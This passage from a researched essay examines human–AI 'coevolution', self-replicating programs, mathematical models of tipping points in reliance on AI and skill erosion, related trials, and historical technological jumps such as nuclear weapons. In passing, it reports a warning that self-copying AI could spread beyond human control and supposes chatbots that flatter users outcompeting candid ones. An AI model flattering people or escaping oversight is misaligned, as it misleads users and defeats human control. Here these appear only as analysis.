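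Those communities still depended on the experimenters to keep choosing them. *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators*, a 2026 preprint, describes a yeast experiment that went a step further. The cells carried two kinds of plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself. One kind had a red marker and the other a green one. The researchers again selected for yellow. At first, yellow cells seldom had yellow offspring, but over 70 rounds they came to have them reliably, because the red and green plasmids had fused with a third that occurs naturally in yeast. By selecting whole cells, the researchers had produced a way for the two plasmids to be inherited together.

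Rainey's equivalent for people would be a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and requires parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would then inherit the partnership with AI as well as their parents' genes, and selection could act on the human and the AI as a pair. He anticipates the objection that AI is only a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody has merged with a hammer. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds in real time, so mutual dependence could deepen much faster.

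By Rainey's own later criteria, humans and AI have not formed a new kind of individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that tools and language have changed human evolution without producing one. He describes AI systems like today's large language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models have no offspring. A human–AI individual would need either AI that reproduces and forms lasting partnerships with people, or AI that children inherit. Another possibility is a company that stores its routines in a portable AI system, which others copy to found similar companies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists social influence, feedback loops and dependence as mechanisms already visible, but these show mutual influence, not shared reproduction. The Max Planck Society's *When does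 a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's latest paper sets out how to recognise a transition to a new kind of individual but does not predict one.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that reproduction and inheritance are just one way for selection to build up adaptations, and he counts neural networks (the type of program behind current AI) among the others. This is a good answer to the objection that AI models can't evolve because they have no offspring. It doesn't support the idea of a combined human-machine individual, because Rainey's definition requires the combination itself to reproduce.

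This version implies a threshold, the point at which the partnership begins to reproduce as a unit. Crossing it could also be very hard to reverse, as it was for mitochondria, which can no longer live alone. But the theory doesn't require the crossing to be quick. Quanta Magazine's *Meet the Eukaryote, the First Cell to Get Organized* (2024) reports that biologists think the first complex cell took at least a billion years of interactions between microbes. Matching the yeast experiment's seventy generations would take humans about 1,750 years. Companies could go through generations faster, and a government could pass Rainey's law in a day, but it would be unlikely to do so in secret. The more realistic concern is that people may not recognise a slow transition while it is under way, because AI would still look like a tool.

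### Programs that began to copy themselves

A much more abrupt transition occurred in an experiment with no humans in it. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters in a tiny programming language. In every round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split it again. While running, the joined program could overwrite any of its own characters. The researchers set no goal and rewarded nothing. Yet in 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took hold within 16,000 rounds.

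The takeover is sudden because each copy makes more copies. A program that overwrites its partner every round doubles in number, and 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. Even allowing for failures and for copies that meet other copies, a good replicator could fill most of the memory in a few dozen rounds, after thousands of rounds without any replicator.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separated the first appearance of a replicator from its takeover. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million tests on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but random drawing with a better mix of characters took only 94,000. So interaction was not an especially good way to find a replicator, although replicators could not spread without it. The pattern resembles the chance escapes in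 tipping-point theory, with a long wait of unpredictable length and then a rapid change. The takeover also had no dependable precursor. In one version of the language, the share of characters that changed per interaction rose from about 1% to 2% beforehand, but in others it stayed roughly constant.

The experiment is weak evidence about human history because it has only one population, whereas coevolution needs two, and its programs are far simpler than any AI model. The result also depends on how easy copying is. No replicators appeared in another language, SUBLEQ, where even the shortest ones people have written by hand are much longer. A large AI model needs specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which people currently provide. The experiment does show that a system can change abruptly without anyone intending it, once copying is easy enough. In a separate essay for the magazine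 Max Planck Research, Rainey (2023) warned that AI able to copy itself with variations would be subject to natural selection and could spread beyond human control. That would be a threshold, but it would come from AI evolving on its own rather than from coevolution with people.

### Is "coevolution" just another name for mutual influence?

Pedreschi and colleagues define human–AI coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. This process involves neither inheritance nor selection. A traffic light with sensors and the drivers who pass it also influence each other continuously, but few people would say that they coevolve. The comparison is imperfect, because retraining changes a recommender system itself, whereas the traffic light only changes colour. Still, replacing "coevolution" with "feedback loop" throughout would not weaken their findings.

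Lee uses "coevolution" in a stronger sense that includes selection. Under selection, features that help a technology spread should become more common even if its designers dislike them and its users don't benefit, which mutual influence alone does not imply. For example, if chatbots that flatter people keep more users than candid ones, flattery should increase among the chatbots that survive, even if every developer would prefer candour. A researcher could test this by tracking such features across many products for several years and checking whether they spread because developers added them on purpose or because the products without them disappeared. A positive result would support coevolution, but it would be as compatible with slow drift as with a tipping point.

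## Could reliance on AI tip abruptly and be hard to reverse?

People who stop practising a task tend to get worse at it, which makes leaving it to AI more attractive. This loop could in principle create a tipping point between two lasting states, one where most people work unaided and stay skilled, and one where most rely on AI and can no longer do without it. Several research groups published mathematical models of the loop in 2026, which show that a tipping point is possible under fairly ordinary assumptions. The experiments so far were not designed to test whether people are near one.

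### How adoption can reinforce itself

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each worker in a population chooses between working alone and working with AI. A worker's skill rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards a floor, η, while they use AI. Sometimes a worker compares results with a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy the method that did better. Workers also occasionally switch methods at random.

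Working alone yields b_h·s, where s is the worker's skill. Using AI yields b_a − c·x, where b_a is the basic benefit of AI and x is the share of workers who use it. The term c·x represents crowding, the loss of value when many people produce similar work. A short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser provides some evidence for this effect. Access to AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

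Suppose that b_h is 1, c is 0.25, η is 0 and the AI benefit is 0.6, and ignore random switching for now. If the share of AI users stays at x for long enough, average skill settles at 1 − x. The advantage of AI over working alone is then

(0.6 − 0.25x) − (1 − x) = 0.75x − 0.4

This is negative when few people use AI and positive when many do. It crosses zero at x = 0.4/0.75, or about 53%.

| Share using AI | Average skill | Payoff from working alone | Payoff from using AI | Advantage of AI |
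|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 53% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

When fewer than 53% of people use AI, those who try it do worse than their colleagues and tend to go back to working alone. Above that threshold, each new user lowers average skill, which makes AI look better to everyone else. The payoff from using AI falls from 0.55 to 0.40 between the first row and the last, but the payoff from working alone falls faster. When everyone uses AI, each worker gets 0.35, compared with 1 when nobody does. Everyone can therefore end up worse off, even though each decision to use AI looked sensible to the person who made it.

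The 53% threshold applies only if skill has had time to adjust. If a fad pushed adoption to 60% while average skill was still 0.8, using AI would yield 0.45 and working alone would yield 0.8, so the fad would fade, given the speeds of change the researchers chose. A population that has already lost much of its skill can tip when adoption is well below 53%. Adoption figures alone therefore aren't enough to tell which side of the threshold a population is on.

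### The way back

To find the hysteresis, Frigerio and colleagues added a little random switching, at a rate of 0.002, and slowly varied the benefit of AI. As the benefit rises from a low level, almost everyone keeps working alone, and only around 5% of workers use AI even at a benefit of about 0.92. Near 0.925 this state disappears, and adoption jumps to more than 99%.

Suppose the benefit then falls, perhaps because AI companies raise their prices. At 0.9 nothing happens, and at 0.6 adoption is still above 99%, although it was below 1% at the same benefit on the way up. Workers return to unaided work only when the benefit drops to about 0.325. Between the two thresholds, whether adoption is high or low depends on the population's history.

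The thresholds are far apart because AI has to outperform skilled workers, whose unaided work is worth nearly 1, before it spreads, but once people rely on it, it only has to outperform people who have lost most of their skill. In this model, skill always recovers with practice. But someone who goes back to working without AI does badly at first, so colleagues who compare results with them have no reason to follow.

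Skill loss seems essential to this kind of trap. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) studies financial markets in which many traders rely on similar AI signals. It proves that, within its class of models, the tipping points on the way up and the way down coincide unless human skill erodes. Other slow-changing factors, such as debt, can also produce hysteresis in markets, but the result helps explain why measurements of skill matter so much here.

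### What weakens the loop

Crowding works against the tipping point. As adoption goes from nobody to everybody, skill loss improves the relative payoff of AI by b_h(1 − η), while crowding reduces it by c. Frigerio and colleagues show that two stable states can exist only if the difference between these exceeds eight times the switching rate:

b_h(1 − η) − c > 8m

With the values above, crowding removes the tipping point once c reaches 0.984, and adoption becomes self-limiting. For example, with c at 1.2, a benefit of 1.1 and no random switching, the advantage of AI is 0.1 − 0.2x, so adoption settles at 50% whether it starts above or below that level. This result depends on crowding growing in proportion to adoption. If similar work loses value mainly at high adoption, a population can still tip between unaided work and partial adoption. If crowding levels off early, the population can tip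 between partial and nearly complete adoption.

The same inequality implies that, with c at 0.25, there is no tipping point if AI users' skill levels off above about 0.73. Assistance that leaves people with three-quarters of their ability could therefore make them somewhat less skilled without trapping them in reliance on AI.

These calculations treat every worker as having the average skill, which exaggerates the danger. People who keep working alone stay in practice, so their work remains competitive even as average skill falls. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 workers with individual skills, the hysteresis was much narrower. In a case where skills changed about as fast as people changed their way of working, the thresholds were about 0.79 and 0.96 instead of 0.325 and 0.925. If people stick with their choices for long enough, the tipping point disappears. By the researchers'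 formula, this happens when a choice typically lasts about four times as long as an unpractised skill takes to halve, which would be roughly eight months for a skill that halves in two months.

However, persistent habits divide the population into experts and people who can do little without AI. A society could avoid collective lock-in and still become very unequal in skill.

Making AI output more varied can also make reliance on AI harder to reverse, because it reduces crowding and so makes AI more attractive when many people already use it. In the individual-skill version, lowering c from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changed the upper threshold, where the population tips, which went from 0.96 to 0.95. But the lower threshold, where the change reverses, fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

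### The same loop in one person

A single user can also have two stable states. In the model in Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a person's competence grows with the steps of a task they do themselves and decays with the steps they hand to a tool. The temptation to hand over more rises sharply once competence falls below a certain level. The competent state disappears when the tool's availability passes a threshold, which in Krakauer's simulations is about 38% of full availability for someone who never learned the skill and about 87% for someone well trained. Training protects people only if they can understand how the tool works and rebuild part of it in their heads, as they can with a map but not with satellite navigation.

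In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) trace the threshold to the part of the loop where the learner delegates more whenever AI seems to do better. In their model, skill runs from 0 to 1, and the AI has a skill of 0.5. If a teacher fixes the share of tasks the learner delegates, skill settles at 0.5 when that share is one third and at about 0.43 when it is 40%, so a small increase in delegation causes a small loss. When learners adjust the share themselves, one with a skill of 0.5 who starts by delegating slightly more than a third of tasks ends up delegating everything and losing the skill, while one who starts slightly below a third ends up fully skilled and delegating nothing.

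An experiment that fixes how much people use AI therefore can't reveal this kind of threshold, no matter how carefully it measures their skill. Neither can a statistical analysis that takes AI use as given.

### Does human ability collapse when AI reaches 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more specific and more alarming claim. They measure AI capability, K, relative to human experts, and report that human capability collapses abruptly once K passes about 0.85. Their model has two equations:

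dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

Here H is human capability and D is the share of tasks people delegate. In the first equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget by delegating them. Learning is proportional to H + ε, where ε is small, so people with almost no skill relearn slowly. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and even more when others delegate too.

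The researchers simulated 100 people with some random variation, 50 times for each value of K. Capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95.

But without the random variation, the tipping point in the equations is K = 1. When a population has full skill and delegates almost nothing, delegation grows at a rate of γ(K − 1). This rate is negative for any K below 1, so the population returns to full skill. That state becomes unstable only when AI matches the best humans. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the lower figure to chance fluctuations that push people past the tipping point early.

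As with any escape driven by chance, the threshold then depends on the amount of noise and where people start. The simulated people start with an average capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks. Any AI with a capability (K) above 0.8 is therefore better than the average person from the first step, which may help explain why the collapse appears just above that level. When the researchers solved the equations without noise, starting from a capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation, human capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. They also define the threshold as the point where average human capability falls most steeply as K rises. Even a smooth decline has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't show that there is a tipping point.

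The main empirical test is a fit to mathematics scores from PISA, an international programme of school tests, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. However, the researchers used each country's internet adoption as the value of D instead of letting the model determine how much people delegate, so the fit involves only the first equation. At any fixed D, that equation has one stable level of skill, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The fit therefore does not test the feedback that creates the threshold.

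Internet adoption is also a doubtful stand-in for delegation to AI, since most of the period came before ChatGPT. Many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish causation. They also compared their equation with three simple curves on the average score of the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA. That series has only seven points, and their equation did only negligibly better than a smooth logistic decline.

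If the threshold really is 0.85, AI passed it some time ago. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averages 0.86 in their table. A less favourable estimate of its bar-exam performance lowers that average to 0.83, but the later models in the table reach 0.94 to 0.96. The model could still be right, because skills take time to decay and exam scores can exaggerate what AI can do at work. But 0.85 is a poor guide to action, since the evidence so far shows no sign of the collapse that should be under way.

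The claim that the collapse would be practically irreversible is also too strong. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their supplement estimates that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units. But solving their equation with their baseline values and no delegation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. In the same model, losing half of one's skill under full delegation takes about 23 units. Recovery therefore takes about four times as long as loss, so the collapse would be a serious problem but far from permanent.

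In the policy results, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability" when K is 0.9. Capability ends at 0.305 instead of 0.159, so people still lose more than two-thirds of full skill. They keep slightly more than half if they do 40% of their tasks unaided.

Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their rates of skill decay but not the existence of thresholds, which is the main weakness of their work. They say the 0.85 figure should be treated as a hypothesis.

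### Thresholds of other kinds

Some models use the language of tipping points for quite different changes. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model growing reliance on AI in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. In their model, as people rely more on AI, they think less, the quality of the data they produce falls, and AI models trained on that data become less capable. The model has a critical level of reliance beyond which a healthy state becomes unstable.

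Their equations don't support this description. The researchers set the level of reliance as an input. For any fixed level above zero, the equations are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. As reliance rises, this equilibrium moves. The "critical threshold" is again the steepest part of a smooth decline, and reducing reliance would bring the system back along the same path. That decline could still be harmful, but it would involve no tipping point or hysteresis. Wu and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework and say they have not validated it quantitatively.

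In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) find bifurcations. They model fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge) separately, and each normally supports the other. If AI greatly weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, the stable state can disappear as AI improves. Unlike in Frigerio and colleagues' model, the population doesn't jump to a second stable state, because none exists within the range where the model makes sense.

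With different settings, the two kinds of intelligence rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. Fluid intelligence ranges from 8.6 to 42.6 on an IQ scale where the average is 100. It is hard to see how this could describe a real population, and the researchers offer it only as a structural possibility. They varied the effects of AI systematically instead of estimating them from data, and other settings make both kinds of intelligence increase. They regard irreversible decline as an open question.

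Sudden change can also occur in models that leave out skill. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) models humans and AI systems that influence one another's opinions. In this model, a tiny increase in the share of AI systems can flip the majority view. The result concerns collective opinion, so it is not evidence for a threshold in people's abilities.

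### What the trials have measured

All these models assume that using AI reduces unaided ability, and there is reasonable evidence that it sometimes does. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, published in PNAS in 2025. According to Jolakoski and colleagues' summary, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better on mathematics practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version of GPT-4 designed to tutor them with hints instead of answers. These students did even better in practice and did not do significantly worse on the exam.

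The result is good evidence that the design of an AI system affects learning. It is weaker evidence that using AI erodes skills, because the students were still learning the material, and those with unrestricted GPT-4 may have learned less than the others without losing anything they already knew. Park and colleagues nevertheless use the 17% gap to estimate a rate of forgetting.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology followed 19 doctors who were already experienced in colonoscopy, which examines the bowel with a camera. Park and colleagues report that after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, the doctors' rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower in relative terms than before when they worked without AI. This is closer to what the models assume, and the consequences for patients could be serious. But the study compared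 a small group before and after using AI, so changes in patients or workload might account for part of the drop.

Shorter experiments point in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. As Frigerio and colleagues describe, people performed better while they had AI but could perform worse afterwards. Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults who wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a chatbot were worse at recalling quotations from their own essays and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing. Only 18 returned for a further session, in which they switched conditions. Neither study establishes a lasting loss of skill.

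None of these studies shows a threshold. Most compare only two or three conditions, such as no AI, a tutor and unrestricted AI, which is too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline. The best evidence on the shape of skill loss comes from older research on disuse. A meta-analysis of 53 studies, which Krakauer uses to fit his model, found that losses grow from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. The fitted curve is smooth and gradually levels off.

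This smoothness is not evidence against a tipping point. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, each person's skill also declines smoothly, and the abrupt change comes from how people choose between AI and unaided work. The trials have measured how AI use affects skill, but with much less attention to whether reduced skill leads people to use AI more. A tipping point requires both parts of this feedback loop.

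The size of the loss also matters. If a 17% or 21% deficit were the most that people ever lost, they would keep about 80% of their ability, which is above the roughly 73% at which the tipping point disappears in the simpler version of Frigerio and colleagues' model with c at 0.25. This comparison is very rough, because an exam score or a detection rate is not the same as skill in the model, and losses could grow with longer use. Still, it suggests that researchers need to find out where the losses level off, as well as whether they occur.

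### What would reveal a tipping point

Krakauer proposes the most direct test, which is to raise the availability of a tool and then lower it for the same people. If there is a tipping point with hysteresis, their skill should collapse at one level of availability and recover only at a much lower one. In his table of evidence, he rates the current support for two stable states, which comes from airline pilots' dependence on automation, as moderate and indirect.

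Such a trial would have to be slow because skill takes time to respond. If researchers raised and lowered availability quickly, skill would lag in both directions and trace a loop even without a tipping point. Suppose an unpractised skill halves in two months. Holding each level for six months would then allow seven-eighths of the adjustment. Five levels on the way up and four on the way down would take four and a half years, and researchers would have to keep participants on the same version of the AI throughout. Participants would also have to be free to decide how often to use it, because the feedback depends on their choices.

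Frigerio and colleagues suggest tests that rely on ordinary records. A researcher could follow thousands of workers, record when each uses AI, and regularly test what they can do without it. This would show how long people stick with a way of working and how quickly their skills change, which largely determine how strong the feedback is. They expect the results to vary by task. AI tends to do better on structured problems than on open-ended ones, so reliance on it might tip among accountants but not among novelists.

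Finding a cluster of highly skilled workers and a cluster of people dependent on AI in such a study would not show that there are two stable states. Frigerio and colleagues obtained this pattern in a simulation with c at 1.2, where the population has only one stable state. It would be stronger evidence if two similar firms with the same AI tools settled at very different levels of use, and stayed there, because one adopted AI before its staff had learned the job and the other afterwards.

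Long outages, price rises and bans could provide further evidence, since they reduce the benefit or availability of AI without an experiment. If people returned to unaided work and regained their skills at about the same point where they had lost them, there would be no hysteresis. Employers would have to test unaided skill before the interruption, because the loss is hard to see while AI is working. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, treats the lost ability as a debt that nobody can normally observe. A hospital that records only the combined detection rate of doctors and AI would not notice that its doctors were getting worse until the AI failed.

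## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

People who expect sudden change in AI often point to nuclear weapons, while people who expect steady progress point to technologies that improved a little every year. History has examples of both, so it matters how common each is. Katja Grace and colleagues measured jumps in historical records for AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs.

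The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the trends. They call a jump "large" if it is at least a hundred years and "robust" if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and just ten events caused all of these jumps.

### How a jump becomes a number of years

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature on record rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic known as YBCO raised the record to 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the record jumped about 140 years ahead of its trend.

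This answer assumes that the record had been rising in a straight line. If it had been rising by a fixed percentage each year, the jump would be only about 33 years. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers pick the shape that seems to fit the earlier data, so the size of a jump depends partly on their judgement.

The choice of trend matters even more for the Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses Royal Navy warships to represent ships in general, and puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Although the hyperbola fit the earlier growth well,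 it was no guide to what would happen near that date. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

These are the ten events, with the jumps as AI Impacts measured them:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
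| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a passenger across the Atlantic | 351 |
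| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |

The largest jumps, measured in years ahead of the trend, are so large partly because the earlier trends were very slow. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures had taken thousands of years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so almost any ambitious building would have been millennia ahead of the trend.

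Progress can also speed up after a jump. After YBCO, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate. The Egyptian pyramids are one exception, since nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterward.

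### Is 32% a usable base rate?

A base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened, is a sensible starting point for a forecast. The 32% is a poor base rate for AI, mainly because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions, some by searching the internet for abrupt-looking graphs, and Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The true share could be higher, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

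The 32% also covers whole histories, some of them thousands of years long, while a forecast about AI concerns the next few years. AI Impacts gives two other rates, which lead to very different answers. The average trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which implies roughly a 1% chance of one over a decade. AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If a record-setting AI model appeared every two months, a decade would have 60 new data points and about a 57% chance of at least one large jump. The 57% is probably far too high, since a field that sets records every two months tends to advance in smaller steps. But the data don't show whether years or records are the right unit.

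The size of the jumps is an even greater problem. In a fast-moving field, a hundred years of progress at the current rate is an enormous amount, and even three years' worth arriving at once could matter a great deal. AI Impacts left jumps of less than ten years out of its totals, so its data are of little use for judging the jumps that people working on AI are most likely to face.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies and judged that between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) had shown a big discontinuity. AI Impacts replied that it had studied seven of the technologies he considered plausible cases and found large jumps in three, which suggests his range could be too low. But some of his categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, and a jump in any one of them would count for the whole category. The rate for a single technology could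 therefore be much lower.

These estimates support only the rough conclusion that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which predates the full results of the historical study, rated the default chance of a particular jump as quite low. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) After finishing the study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

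### Records that jumped while little else changed

The first transatlantic telegraph is an extreme case of a jump with a narrow effect. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. Short messages could therefore arrive far sooner than before, but at that speed a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

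Several of the other record-breakers also served their main purpose poorly. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it laid the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air but could hit only targets the size of a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building. A jump like this comes more from a change in what people want than from new technical ability.

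Across the whole collection, jumps were also more common in product features, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to the purpose of the activity, such as how well a treatment works. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends for features, and 0.7 in the other 22. One likely reason is that people search hard for improvements in measures they care a lot about, and find many small ones. Communication across the Atlantic fits this explanation. Message speed jumped thousands of years ahead of its trend, but the amount of data that cables could carry across the ocean rose smoothly between 1956 and 2018. So did a broader measure, capacity multiplied by distance, from 1840 to 2015.

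Slow adoption can also smooth out a jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seeds, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend in the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. But American cotton production was already rising just as fast before the gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterwards. Penicillin also caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Earlier treatments were about as effective for those who took them, although far more unpleasant.

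### Who could have foreseen nuclear energy?

Nuclear energy is a better test of the "no warning" claim, because the jump was large and important, and historians have a good record of who knew what. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". His full sentence, which Badash (1986) quotes in a history of how physicists reacted to fission, limited the claim to the means then available and to "our present knowledge". He was right about 1933, but the remark was of little use as a forecast because it left out how quickly that knowledge might change.

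In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and thought of a mechanism the same day, 12 September, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. If an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, those two could trigger two more atoms. Ten steps would produce about a thousand neutrons, and twenty steps about a million. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and had the patent kept secret. But the Nuclear Museum notes that scientists still did not know which elements would work. In an interview for Web of Stories, a physicist who knew Szilard recalled that Szilard had tried beryllium and failed.

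At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. Szilard now had a candidate for a chain reaction, although nobody yet knew whether fission released the extra neutrons needed to sustain one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published by If Anyone Builds It, a website that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recounts how Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the idea. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote. Fermi's estimate was reasonable given the evidence, and Rabi was also right, because a 10% chance of a bomb is high enough to act on.

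By 1942 Fermi's team was building the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite under a grandstand in Chicago. In such a pile, the neutron level rises sharply before the reaction becomes self-sustaining, which provides a warning. Suppose each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. The reaction sustains itself when *k* reaches 1. Below that, every chain dies out, but the pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − *k*). This multiplier is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99.

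Adding material to the pile raises *k*, so the neutron count climbs well before the threshold. If the builders plot one divided by the count against the size of the pile, the line falls towards zero as the pile nears its critical size, so they can estimate that size before reaching it. Each burst of neutrons also takes longer to fade as *k* approaches 1, much like the critical slowing down of a lake near its tipping point. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes the final test as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and measurement. The pile reached a self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942.

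The amount of warning therefore varied widely between observers. The team had neutron counts, while a physicist outside the secret project could have known from 1939 that a chain reaction was plausible, but not whether anyone was close to achieving one. Newspaper readers had heard Rutherford's opinion in 1933 and had good reason to doubt it by 1940, when the press was reporting on fission and speculating about atomic bombs. But they couldn't follow the work, which the American government kept secret until it dropped the first bomb in 1945. Szilard had the longest notice, nine years before the reactor, but in 1933 he couldn't have known that a suitable element existed.

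### Why the bomb was such a large jump

Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to roughly twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, and more than 3,000 years ahead under other reasonable choices of trend.

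In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) offers a physical explanation for the jump in explosive power. A kilogram of uranium contains about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and engineers had nothing in between to use first. Even a very wasteful bomb was therefore far stronger than any chemical explosive. Grace adds that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which made a weak first bomb more or less impossible.

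A reader objected in the comments that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. But it was small, so it was still very powerful for its weight, which is what this trend measures. The energy gap therefore seems to explain more of the jump than the critical mass does, and AI Impacts reached the same conclusion in a later analysis.

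Money was important too. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A contributor to the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people give the physics too much credit for the bomb's suddenness and overlook the huge effort to produce uranium and plutonium. Both explanations can be true, since the energy gap determined the size of the jump and wartime spending made it happen sooner.

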